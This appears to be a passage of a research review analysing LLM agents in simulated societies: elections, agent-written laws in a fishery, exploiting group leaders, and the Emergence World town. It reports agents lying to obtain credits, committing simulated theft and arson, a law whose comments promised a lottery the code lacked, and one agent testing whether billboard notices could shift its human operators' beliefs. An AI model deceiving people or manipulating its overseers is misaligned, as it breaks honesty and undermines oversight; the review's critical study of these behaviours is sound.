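### Why the incumbent stayed

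In single-model groups, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. In groups that mixed five of the six models, the manager changed in 4 of 48 elections, each time from Claude to Grok or from Grok to Claude. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that diversity "appears to be a governance requirement".

Four changes are too few to support that. If they had fallen at random among the 75 elections, all four would have landed in mixed groups about 16 per cent of the time. Elections within one run are also not independent, because the same incumbent stands each time. The number of elections is puzzling too, because six models with five runs each and at least three elections per run should have produced 90 or more in single-model groups alone. The better-supported finding is that incumbents won 71 of the 75 elections across both kinds of group.

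The votes were spread over several candidates, and the incumbent won because its opponents split the rest. The agents therefore did not all favour the same candidate, as agents with the same preferences might. They also cannot all have preferred themselves, because five agents voting for themselves would produce a five-way tie, and a random draw would then remove the incumbent four times out of five. Incumbents must have drawn at least one extra vote, and two votes out of five are enough if the other three go to three different challengers.

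A milder version of the shared-preferences explanation is more plausible. In a single-model group, every challenger runs on the same model as the incumbent, so voters have little reason to expect a better manager. The post was unpaid in these elections, and using its powers cost the holder tokens, so challengers had no financial reason to want it. Most of these groups were also contributing reliably, so keeping the manager may have been sensible. The experiment never planted a bad manager to test whether voters would remove it.

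A habit of agreeing would also favour whoever is ahead. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.4 per cent when the peers were supposedly from their own model family, and 6.9 per cent when they were supposedly from another. Only the drop for the other-family label was statistically significant. These effects depend on labels, and agents in the Hierarchical Game normally saw only numbers such as "Agent 3". The effects also shrank when models reasoned before answering, as the Hierarchical Game's response format requires.

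Agents that run on the same model may tend to agree even without labels. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent collecting other agents' views sided more often with those that ran on its own model, perhaps because their reasoning resembled its own, and mixed groups took longer to converge. This could give an incumbent in a single-model group a slight advantage. Repetition could add to that advantage in any group, since *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that five of six models conformed more when told that someone would evaluate the vote afterwards. But the votes did not gather behind one candidate, as they would have if the agents had a strong tendency to agree.

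The manager's title is another possible advantage. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models deferred mainly to more capable partners, and that status labels mattered when capabilities were equal. In a single-model group, all five agents are equally capable and only one is called the manager. This would explain both the entrenchment and the few changes in mixed groups, but the Hierarchical Game never included a manager without the title.

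Early luck can also become permanent when agents see what others have chosen. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recommend songs one after another, with each population running on a single model. When agents could see earlier recommendations, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did in 12 of 13 models, and in all 13 when the list was also sorted by popularity. In the Hierarchical Game, every agent sees the full history and the incumbent speaks before its challengers, but its researchers did not vary either condition.

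*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why mixed groups might behave differently. Its agents repeatedly chose among meaningless labels, hearing one another's choices, until they all used the same one. In single-model populations, chance decided which label won, but in mixtures of a large, a medium and a small model from one family, the strongest model's label won most often. If elections worked the same way, the strongest model would win office and keep it, whereas Claude and Grok traded places. But when the researchers mixed three similar-sized models from different families, no model clearly dominated, so two evenly matched models might well alternate.

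The simplest explanation is the order of the candidates or their numbers. In *LLM Voting* (2024), reversing a list of 24 projects changed the collective choice of LLaMA-2 agents, while GPT-4 agents were steadier until the researchers reversed the projects' identification numbers. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found a preference for early positions in long lists even after the researchers reversed the numbering. Such biases may be weaker in a short ballot with stronger models. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), GPT-4o picked the first of two options 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. Seyedin and colleagues do not report which agent numbers won, or whether they shuffled the numbers. If Agent 0 won most of the elections, the results would mostly reflect its number or position rather than politics.

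The published data therefore rule out both unanimous support and pure self-voting. They cannot separate a mild tendency to agree from the effects of the title, the incumbent's opening speech or a low agent number. Vote counts by agent number would settle part of this without new experiments. A run-off between the top two candidates would show whether incumbents stay in office only because their opponents split the vote.

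### Rank that no rule assigns

In the clan simulation by Ji and colleagues, nobody holds office and no proposal is binding. The Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong described rural society as a "differential order", in which circles of obligation surround each person and weaken with distance, like ripples. Ji and colleagues built the simulation to test whether such an order, including a ranking of authority, can arise without rules that prescribe it.

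The measure of authority compares the labour plan that one agent proposes for another with the plan the other finally adopts. The closer the match, the higher the proposer's score. An agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero by definition, so part of the strong association between proposing and authority is built into the measure. Plans can also match closely without any influence. If one clan is much better at producing a certain good, anyone can propose that its members produce it, and they would probably have done so anyway. Measuring influence would require knowing what they would have done without the proposal.

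With DeepSeek-V3 and equal skills, average authority was 0.186 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most agents scored low and a few scored high throughout the 30 rounds, a pattern Ji and colleagues call durable stratification. In their regressions, however, an agent's past authority did not significantly predict its later authority, whether the clans had equal or different skills. The group may have had a steady number of leaders, with different agents taking turns.

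Kinship explains less than the theory suggests. Among agents with equal skills, those who belonged to a clan and felt close to those around them had more authority (an interaction coefficient of 0.603). The coefficient fell to 0.114 and was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for how much each agent proposed. One clan ended with an average utility (the simulation's measure of consumption) of 51.0, compared with 42.4 for the other clan and 42.9 for agents without kin. Both clans had six members and the same skills, so kinship cannot account for the gap between them. Random differences in the agents' preferences or the order in which they acted might explain it.

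The regressions use 540 observations, which equals 18 agents times 30 rounds. Ji and colleagues ran each condition five times, so the observations must come from a single run or from averages over the five.

The design set much of the social structure in advance, including clan membership, how close the agents felt to each other at the start, and a "kinship protection floor", apparently a minimum level of closeness between relatives. Closeness, scored from 1 to 5, affects whom an agent can talk to. In each round, the software links pairs of agents at random, with an average probability of 55 per cent for the closest pairs and 15 per cent for the most distant, and then divides the network into communities. Agents discuss and propose only within their community. Only 6.9 per cent of proposals went from one clan to the other, but the software had already made agents from different clans less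 likely to meet.

The agents' reasoning also followed sociological theory. After each round, they were prompted to rate how others' actions affected their status and power, judge the others morally, and update their closeness scores according to set triggers. The prompts contained no reference to Fei and no instruction to obey elders, and Ji and colleagues are right that this leaves room for unplanned results. They also concede that the models' training data may have contributed.

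Average authority fell sharply when the researchers removed these theoretical components. For DeepSeek-V3, it fell by 70 per cent, while the share of proposals addressed to others fell from 44 to 14 per cent. Agents that seldom propose to others cannot score high on this measure of authority, so the components may have created rank mainly by making agents address one another. But authority also fell with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, whose share of proposals to others barely changed, so proposing less cannot be the whole explanation. The published results for GPT-4o-mini match DeepSeek-V3's to the last digit on almost every measure in this test, which suggests a copying error. The 70 per cent fall in authority reported for both may therefore come from only one model.

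Teams without assigned roles seldom develop a lasting leader. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) examined 707 runs in which such teams worked on technical problems and shared a forum. All the agents used the same Qwen model. In 149 runs, agents gave at least eight instructions to named teammates. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of these. All five involved small teams working on the same task, locating the source of a groundwater contamination.

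In one of the five, an agent spent about five hours dividing the work, setting rules and settling disputes. It wrote 31 of the 56 instructions to named teammates and at one point told another agent to hold. Each agent could submit an answer only once every two minutes, which gave the team something to coordinate. The team's best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 out of 100 while this agent was in charge and reached 73.05 after the agent stopped, which placed the run fourth among ten teams of that size.

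## Agents that write their own rules and choose their own centres

In the earlier experiments, researchers designed the posts of king, elected leader and manager, and the agents could at most choose who filled them. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 let agents shape the institution itself. In GovSim-SelfGovern, which Gregory Rehm of Meta describes in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents share a fishery and write its laws as computer code. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), 30 agents decide whether to follow a leader, become one or stay on their own.

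### A law from draft to execution

GovSim-SelfGovern keeps the lake that Piatti and colleagues designed, where the fish double each round, but its agents also have to eat. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round, so five agents need 35. An agent that catches less than 7 must cover the difference from its savings, and if it cannot, it starves and leaves the game for good. The game lasts up to 12 rounds.

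After each harvest the agents discuss the lake, and each may then draft one law as a short program in Python. A law can do any of these things:

- cap an agent's catch, and set the share of any excess that the software confiscates
- move resources between the agents' savings and a common treasury
- remove agents from the fishery, or limit how many it may hold

In one run, the lake was shrinking to a size that could feed only four agents. In the fourth round, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and proposed a law setting a "survival population limit". If the stock falls below 60 per cent of the lake's capacity, the law's code calculates how many agents the lake can feed and removes the rest, starting with the newest.

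The software first tried the law on a copy of the fishery. This trial catches programs that crash or break the fixed rules, for instance by creating resources from nothing. An author whose law fails gets up to two chances to repair it. This law passed. The stock was still above 60 per cent, so the trial changed nothing.

The law then went to a vote. Voters see a law's name, its author, a one-sentence summary and a list of what changed in the trial, including the name of anyone it removed, but they do not see the code. This law had no such list because nothing had changed in its trial. It passed by three votes to two. From then on the software ran it at the start of every round, and in the next round the stock was low enough for it to remove a member without another vote. All five agents had joined at the same time, so "newest first" could not separate them, and the program selected the member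 to remove by position in its list of agents. The remaining agents reached the end without starving.

GovSim-SelfGovern differs from most earlier work on rule-making by agents because its software automatically carries out every law that passes, which brings formal and effective authority much closer together. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents vote on harvest norms written in plain language and judge for themselves who has broken them. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents vote to add, modify or repeal rules, but the rules are only guidance for the agents to read. Agents in *NomicLaw* (2025) earn points when their proposed law wins the vote, but the law never takes effect. *Law in Silico* (2025) leaves legislation to a separate module, so the agents being governed do not ratify it. In *Corrupted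 by Reasoning* (2025), agents only choose between two ready-made institutions, one with punishments and rewards and one without.

### Abundance and scarcity

Rehm ran the game five times in each condition with each of eight models, and a single model played all five agents in each run. The control groups could talk but could not make laws. A run counts as a success if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves. The study calls this "intact-community survival", although a community that has expelled members also counts as intact.

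| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 30 of 40 (75.0%) |
| Duress | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 2 of 40 (5.0%) |
| Fatal scarcity | falls to 28 | 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

*Runs of GovSim-SelfGovern that lasted 12 rounds without starvation.*

Under abundance, law-making raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points. Rehm matched each run with laws to one without. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3 only the group without (p = 0.035). This was one of six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.211, so the evidence is weak. The study reports no confidence interval for the gain, but the counts imply a 95 per cent interval of very roughly 5 to 40 points, before any correction. Groups with laws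 also lasted a little longer, 11.05 ± 0.79 rounds against 9.97 ± 1.16.

The average also combines very different results across models. Four of the nine extra successes came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose groups failed every time without laws and succeeded in four of five runs with them. With laws, Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

The advantage had already disappeared under duress. All five agents could have survived there without expelling anyone if they had adapted to the shrinking lake and saved fish from the early, richer rounds. Even with laws, they took more than the sustainable catch in about 53 per cent of rounds. A reluctance to remove members cannot explain this failure, and that matters for explaining the next one.

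Scarcity doesn't damage every group of agents in the same way. *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs from which agents could earn energy. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but three small models remained active throughout. Those agents could respond by choosing their jobs better. Under fatal scarcity in Rehm's fishery, the lake alone can't feed five agents for long, however skilled they are, so the group must live on savings, shrink or starve.

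### Voting on who must go

At its final size, the lake yields 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents. The agents often saw that the solution was to remove members. In the 40 fatal runs with ordinary voting, they drafted 147 laws that could do so, and five passed. For 118 of these laws, the ballot showed that someone would be removed, and only two of those passed. Agents voted for a bill 6 per cent of the time when it would have removed them, and only 18 per cent of the time when it would have spared them.

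Rehm calls ratification the bottleneck. The bills did fail at that stage, but not every rejection was a mistake. Of those 118 bills, 91 would have removed two or more agents at once, when one agent leaving early enough would have been sufficient. Only one of the 91 passed. The agent that wrote it promised a fair lottery in the code's comments, but the code did not contain one. The bill expelled four of the five agents, including its writer, and three of the four voted for their own removal. The run in which it passed was the only one of the 40 to succeed, and it ended with a single agent fishing.

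Three variations under fatal scarcity help to separate the causes. When one agent could enact laws without a vote, every removal law took effect, yet only 6 of 40 runs succeeded. These dictators passed only 3.27 laws per run, so the result does not isolate the effect of abolishing the vote. When the agents reasoned at length before proposing and voting, 11 runs succeeded, all by shrinking the community. The runs in this group that lasted 12 rounds ended with about two agents on average, half the number the lake could support. When the agents started with a treasury of 100 units, 11 runs also succeeded, but ten of these kept all five agents alive. Five agents on the shrunken lake are 7 units short each round, so 100 units can cover the gap for the whole game if the agents pass a law to share them out. With the treasury, the agents made almost no proposals to expel anyone.

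The vote also depended on what the ballot showed. Rehm put versions of one removal law from an earlier run to all eight models and collected 2,382 usable votes. When the law would remove an agent immediately and the ballot named the victim, 8.3 per cent approved. When the law would remove an agent only if the stock later fell to 10 units, so that the ballot named nobody, 54.7 per cent approved. Adding a sentence that named the future victim reduced this to 32.6 per cent. Most voters understood what they were approving. Two-thirds of those who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in their reasons, as did 80 per cent of those who saw the full code.

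Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more to these collectives than their ethical beliefs. The experiment does not quite show this, because deferring a removal until a crisis also changes its substance, since the removal may never happen. Across all the live games, groups enacted 66 laws whose removals did not take effect at the vote, and the run went on to remove someone in only 24 of those cases. An agent could reasonably accept that risk while rejecting an expulsion that was certain. A follow-up test separated naming from timing and found that timing had the larger effect. Leaving the name off an immediate removal raised approval from 9.3 to 15.0 per cent, while deferring an unnamed removal raised it to 55.0 per cent.

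Models' willingness to accept their own removal was even less stable. In a separate set of 5,760 votes on a law that removed one named agent, models accepted their own removal 4 per cent of the time under abundance and 34 per cent under fatal scarcity. Under fatal scarcity, a note about duty to the community at the start of the prompt raised the figure to 91 per cent, and a note telling agents to put their own survival first cut it to 2.5 per cent. The community note also praised removal laws and promised that sacrifice would "be rewarded", so Rehm treats its result as an upper limit on the effect of framing.

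Procedure mattered more to voters than harm to a colleague. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 points when voters read a note that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning, and by 10 points when the note was instead that the removed agent would not survive long. Under every note, agents voiced an ethical concern in at least 90 per cent of votes, so these concerns did little to predict how an agent would vote.

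### Why a leader might prefer a smaller group

Rehm's agents belong to one community and cannot leave it. If they could join a rival group or start their own, they would have another way to restrain whoever is in charge. A system with several such groups is *polycentric*, meaning that several largely independent centres make decisions and no single authority stands above them all. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described such political systems in a 1961 study of how metropolitan areas govern themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts polycentric governance of AI agents with "singular" governance, in which one organisation deploys every agent and decides all the rules.

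*The Delegation Dilemma* models how competition between centres could discourage them from exploiting the agents they lead, and why it might fail to. Each agent either stays alone or joins a group led by a *centre*, which decides on behalf of its *delegates*. Members split a fixed cost, so each member's share is smaller in a bigger group. But the centre can exploit its delegates, for example by favouring itself when it divides resources.

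| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | number of agents | 30 |
| *m* | size of a group, including its centre | varies |
| *κ* | cost that each group pays per round | 1 |
| *ℓ* | what a delegate loses per round by giving up control | 0.6 |
| *d* | what a centre takes per round from each exploited delegate | 0.4 |
| *L* | rounds in an epoch, during which nobody can leave | 5 |
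| *δ* | chance that the game continues after each round | 0.99 |
| *α* | chance that an exploited delegate finds out and leaves when the epoch ends | 1 |

An agent on its own pays *κ* each round. A delegate pays *κ*/*m* + *ℓ*, plus *d* if the centre exploits it. A centre pays *κ*/*m* and collects *d* from each delegate it exploits. Joining an honest centre is therefore worthwhile when the saving on the shared cost is at least as large as the loss of control:

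*κ* − *κ*/*m* ≥ *ℓ*

With the values in the table, the saving is 0.5 in a group of two and 0.67 in a group of three. Since *ℓ* is 0.6, the smallest worthwhile group has three members.

The upper limit comes from the centre's temptation. If it exploits one delegate from the start of an epoch, it collects *d* for up to *L* rounds, which is worth *d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)/(1 − *δ*) once each round is weighted by the chance that the game lasts that long. If the delegate then leaves, the centre has one member fewer to share the cost, so its own share rises from *κ*/*m* to *κ*/(*m* − 1), an increase of *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)) in every later round. The centre has no reason to exploit the delegate when

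*α* · *δ*ᴸ · *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)) ≥ *d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)

In the simulation, the centre gains 1.96 by exploiting one delegate. If that delegate leaves, the centre loses 2.26 in a group of seven, 1.70 in a group of eight and only 0.11 in a group of 30. The threat of leaving therefore deters exploitation in groups of up to seven. Members of large groups save the most by belonging, but the centre loses the least when one of them leaves.

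Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove the result for any cost per member that does not rise as the group grows, provided the saving from each additional member does not rise either. If 30 agents are all to have an honest centre, they must split into groups of three to seven, so there must be five to ten centres. These arrangements could keep centres honest, but the proof does not show that agents will find them.

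### Thirty agents on the move

The simulation used GPT-6 Luna for all 30 agents and ran for 20 epochs of five rounds each. Its instructions told each agent to maximise its own total payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment". After each epoch, exploited delegates had to leave their centre. Every centre then decided whether to carry on, and its remaining delegates decided whether to stay. Free agents could volunteer to lead, and the software picked one volunteer at random as a new centre. The others then joined an available centre or stayed alone.

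Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran five pairs of simulations, using the same random draws for both runs in a pair. One run in each pair had a centralised start, in which a randomly chosen agent led all 30. The other had a decentralised start, in which every agent began alone, one volunteer became a centre, and the others could choose whether to join it.

| Outcome | Centralised start | Decentralised start |
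|---|---|---|
| Epochs with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of delegates' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from grouping | 104.4% | 91.9% |

*Results of five pairs of simulations in* The Delegation Dilemma.

Both starts led to the same kind of instability. Agents gathered in large groups to save on costs, centres exploited them, delegates left, and new groups formed. No run settled into a lasting arrangement. Delegates still fared worse after the centralised start. In four of its five runs they were collectively worse off than if each had stayed alone, which is why the centres' share of the gains exceeds 100 per cent. After the decentralised start, delegates gained a little in all five runs. The published averages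 cover whole runs, so they do not show whether the gap was closing by the end. The shares of the gains also appear to include the first epoch, when 29 delegates in each centralised run had no way to leave. The difference is only suggestive, because there were just five pairs of runs and no statistical tests.

Exploited delegates always did worse than lone agents, since they lost 0.6 in control and 0.4 to the centre on top of their share of the cost. Agents kept joining anyway, perhaps because joining a large group was a reasonable gamble even in a population of dishonest centres. If a centre exploits a delegate half the time, a delegate in a group of six loses about 0.97 a round on average, slightly less than the 1 it would lose alone.

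### Whether the simulation supports the model

Groups of the predicted size appeared in every run, but the test was lenient. The model requires at least five centres, with all 30 agents in groups of three to seven. The simulation counts an epoch as polycentric if it has as few as two such groups, even if the other agents are alone or in one huge group. Agents spent less than a third of their time in groups of the predicted size. The simulation also lacks a comparison with agents that join groups at random, which would sometimes form two small groups too.

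The centres' behaviour fits the model only loosely. In groups of three to seven, where exploitation is unprofitable under the model, Luna started exploiting at least one more delegate in 20.8 per cent of its decisions. The rate rose to 28.0 per cent in larger groups, which is the right direction but a modest difference. Luna's rate across all groups was 31.8 per cent, higher than either figure, so its rate in groups of two must have been higher still. Under the model, a centre with a single delegate has the most to lose from a departure. But a delegate in a group of two pays 1.1 a round, more than it would pay alone, and will probably leave anyway, so the centre may as well exploit it.

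A more basic problem is that the simulation drops the model's assumption that a delegate who leaves is never replaced. Centres in the simulation can recruit new members, and before each later choice a former delegate has an even chance of regaining the option to return. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues included this to stop the population from fragmenting simply because agents ran out of centres to join. The reason is sensible, but a centre then loses less from a departure than the formula assumes, so the limit of seven no longer follows.

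The researchers replayed 1,988 of Luna's exploitation decisions with the larger GPT-6 Sol, giving it the same history and choices. Sol started new exploitation in 41.8 per cent of them. When only Sol exploited, its explanations mostly discussed how soon departing members would return or be replaced, while Luna's focused on the higher costs after they left. Sol's reasoning was sounder if vacancies filled quickly. However, such explanations may not reveal what caused a decision, and Sol never faced the consequences of its choices.

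Both models almost always volunteered to lead, Luna in 96.5 per cent of its chances and Sol in 99.2 per cent. This is unsurprising, because a centre avoids the loss that comes with giving up control, and a centre without followers loses no more than a lone agent. A model's willingness to lead predicted almost nothing about how it would treat its followers.

All ten runs of the simulation used one set of values, so they illustrate the model's mechanism but do not test its thresholds. A test would vary those values and check whether behaviour changes at the predicted group size. For instance, the formula gives a limit of 16 members when epochs last one round and 3 members when they last 20. Running both cases, with and without replacements, would show whether large groups fail for the reason proposed in the model.

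### What the agents could not change

Rehm's agents wrote the laws, but Rehm limited what those laws could change. The agents could not change the majority rule or require voters to see the code. Unlike the residents of the simulated town Emergence World, they also could not amend a constitution. The validator blocked any law that would ration an agent below what it needed to survive. This kept the agents from starving one another by law, but it left expulsion as the only legal way to reduce how much the group ate.

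The agents in *The Delegation Dilemma* chose their leaders but had no say over the leaders' powers. The software fixed the order of decisions, detected every act of exploitation and forced the victim out, so leaving was only partly a choice. Agents could not talk, and the software kept each delegate's treatment private, so exploited delegates could not warn others and a centre could keep recruiting without getting a bad reputation. These restrictions suit a study of exit on its own, but they probably make exploitation more profitable than it would be if agents could share their experiences.

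Agents with more freedom form alliances that no rule provides for. *SCARCE* (2026) studied agents that bid and negotiated while working on code. In the part of a run that the researchers classified, four of the newer and stronger models formed coalitions in 10 to 27 per cent of rounds. The environment supplied the bidding system, but the agents worked out the coalitions themselves. Delegates able to do the same could threaten to leave together, and a centre that ignores the loss of one follower in 30 would find it much harder to ignore the loss of ten.

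## Emergence World: fifteen days of self-government in a simulated town

Unlike Rehm's agents, the residents of Emergence World, a simulated town, had a constitution they could amend during the fifteen-day run. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the town with ten agents each. Four copies each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The towns were otherwise identical at the start, but in two of them every agent died, and in a third no agent committed a crime. The researchers all work for Emergence AI, which built the platform.

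### Life in the town

Each agent has a name, a profession and a short description of its mission. Kade, the risk researcher, is supposed to take gambles that other agents avoid. Flora, the resource strategist, tracks who has money and campaigns for taxes and bounties. Lovely, the community anchor, organises events and preserves the town's history. The agents move between more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and act through more than 120 tools. They store memories of events, write diaries and keep notes on their relationships.

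An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it must go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. Every few days, agents can earn more by presenting their recent achievements to their peers, who vote on who deserves a grant. An agent can also ask others for credits or steal them.

The town begins with a constitution of five articles:

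1. Agents may amend the constitution through proposals.
2. Every agent must take part in public life and vote, using its own judgement.
3. An agent's standing depends on what it measurably contributes.
4. Agents may rename or redefine themselves but remain responsible for what they did before.
5. Agents earn credits by contributing to the town, and they must show evidence of their work.

Under the constitution, a proposal passes when 70 per cent of all agents, including its author, support it. In a full town, that means the author and six others. Akkil and colleagues elsewhere describe the threshold as 70 per cent of the agents present, but their account of the Claude town, where six votes besides the author's were enough, matches the constitution. A successful proposal can add an article, move credits, register a new tool, create an agent or delete one.

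The Town Hall Administrator, a language model that the residents cannot see, carries out the proposals that pass. This makes enforcement less certain than in Rehm's fishery, where laws ran as code. In the mixed town, the administrator marked a proposal to create a new resident called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for the arrival, and two published a welcome letter. Akkil and colleagues count a claim about Lux as misinformation, although the agent that made it may have trusted the proposal's official status.

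The town is a sandbox in the broad sense, although Akkil and colleagues say it is not one, because its clock and weather follow New York's and its agents can read the news and search the web. A news story can change what the agents do, but they can affect the outside world much less, since they run their code in isolation and have limited internet access. They can still influence people who read what they publish. According to Emergence AI's launch post, *Emergence World*, an agent called Mira tested whether notices on the town billboard could change what its human operators believed.

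### Limits in software and rules in words

Some limits in the town are physical. An agent can recharge only at home, spend only credits it has, and punch only someone nearby. The software blocks any action that would break these limits, whatever the agent argues.

The simulation does not block agents from committing crimes. The tools for punching, stealing and arson all work, and an agent learns that using them is illegal only from their descriptions and a few lines in the prompt. Akkil and colleagues included these tools deliberately to create moral dilemmas. As in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, agents can show restraint only where the forbidden action is possible.

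The prompt is inconsistent about crime. Agents have to maintain their "Influence" as well as their energy, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating people among the ways to maintain Influence, then adds that physical violence is criminal. It describes theft as "not recommended" as well as illegal. It advises using the arson tool only if the character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like a stage direction. The crime counts therefore don't show whether a model that sets fire to the library is defying a rule or playing a role that the prompt seems to suggest.

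It is also unclear how much the agents were told about lying. Akkil and colleagues state that every agent received prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding through the prompt, the constitution and the tool descriptions. But the constitution's five articles mention none of these acts and set no penalty for them. The prohibitions they reproduce from the prompt and tool descriptions cover only violence, theft and arson. They also define deception as a "soft" violation, meaning one that breaks no explicit rule.

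Akkil and colleagues conclude that designers should make dangerous actions impossible to call unless a verifier has confirmed that the conditions for them are met. They argue that a software check holds even if the model doesn't comply, while a rule in a prompt holds only as long as the model's training makes it comply. They cite theoretical work that says training and filtering can never guarantee compliance.

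The advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because none of the five towns had a locked arson tool for comparison. The experiment also illustrates a limit of the advice, since a designer can easily remove arson from a town but cannot remove lying without also removing the tools agents need for honest conversation.

### Five towns after fifteen days

The next table combines the paper's results with the crime totals from the company's post. A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson, although the definition may differ between the two publications.

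| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes cast | Votes in favour | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | a moderate number | 55–85% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | a large number | near 55% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | few | 55–85% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | no votes | 0 |

*Outcomes of the representative run in each of the five towns.*

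The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day, but the Grok agents all died within four days, while all ten Gemini agents survived. Crime alone can't explain the Grok deaths, since agents in Emergence World die only if they run out of energy or the others vote to delete them. Press coverage still focused on the Grok town, and Angelo (2026) put its 180 crimes and its extinction in the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*.

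Theft may have contributed to the deaths. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian news report, breaks the Grok total down into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. A thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and the whole town started with only 30, so some victims may have had nothing left to recharge with. Confirming this would require a cause of death for each agent.

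The GPT-5-mini agents broke hardly any rules but still died within seven days, because they did not do what was necessary to survive. They submitted proposals to the town hall but never voted on them, even though the constitution makes voting a duty. Neither the software nor the agents enforced that duty. Akkil and colleagues label this town "dysfunction without governance", but they define that label as requiring an intact population. They define "collapse" as the loss of more than half of a town's agents, so the GPT-5-mini town should have the same label as the Grok town.

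Claude's agents, by contrast, passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, a requirement that public research claims be testable, and a system of reputation scores. At least some of these measures restated what the researchers had written, though Akkil and colleagues call the legislation spontaneous. Flora proposed the tax, and Flora's instructions are to push for taxes and to make doing nothing expensive. The third article already required proof for any claim of discovery. The number of articles shows how much the agents legislated but, as Akkil and colleagues acknowledge, not whether anyone obeyed.

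The meaning of the 98 per cent approval rate is open to dispute. Akkil and colleagues classify rates of 55 to 85 per cent as healthy, lower rates as gridlock and higher rates as rubber-stamping. They chose this band themselves and offer no evidence that it separates good government from bad. Emergence AI concluded in its post that meaningful dissent was largely absent from the Claude town, while the later paper suggests that the large number of votes indicates active participation. The post also places the mixed town inside the healthy band, while the paper places it close to gridlock.

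The voting procedure pushes the approval rate up. A proposal passes automatically as soon as six agents besides the author have approved it, so the remaining three may never vote, and an opponent who arrives after that is not counted. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, about what one would expect if most votes ended at the sixth approval. Even if every law had passed by six votes to one, the approval rate would have been 86 per cent, which still counts as rubber-stamping.

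The study's eleven indicators count votes, articles, crimes and friendships, but they don't show who governed because they don't record which agents' proposals passed. Seven agents might have taken turns writing the Claude town's laws, or Flora might have written most of them while the others approved. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded boss approves whatever subordinates propose, and agents who approve 98 per cent of the time could be doing the same. Sorting the 58 proposals by author would be a simple way to find out.

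### No crimes and the most confirmed lies

Akkil and colleagues measured deception separately from crime. Crimes are easy to count because each requires a special tool, but finding lies means comparing what the agents said with the facts. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns, 50 at a time, and it flagged 81 of them as deceptive. They then checked every flag against the town's records, mainly the ledger of credit transfers.

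| Town | Confirmed | Impossible to check | False alarms | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Mixed | 12 | 9 | 7 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Statements flagged as deception in Emergence World, and what the records showed.*

In the typical confirmed case of deception, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, and asked each of them for one, although the ledger showed that it had credits. The ledger also showed that some agents flagged as deceptive had told the truth. One Gemini agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. The classifier labeled the complaint a fabrication, but the records confirmed both crimes. Without this check, the agent would have been counted as lying, and the mixed town would have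 looked almost as deceptive as Claude's.

The 11 experiments were peculiar to the Claude town. Its agents had planned to publish false claims to see whether others would catch them, in keeping with the town's laws on testable claims. Akkil and colleagues set these cases aside because whether an approved experiment counts as a violation depends on how "violation" is defined.

One town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. The simplest explanation is that the tools for theft, violence and arson carry a label saying their use is criminal, while the tools for speech carry no warning about lying. A model that is careful about explicit prohibitions would avoid the labelled tools but might still exaggerate its poverty. It would also have a motive, because agents buy energy with credits, and an agent that won't steal credits has to earn them or ask for them.

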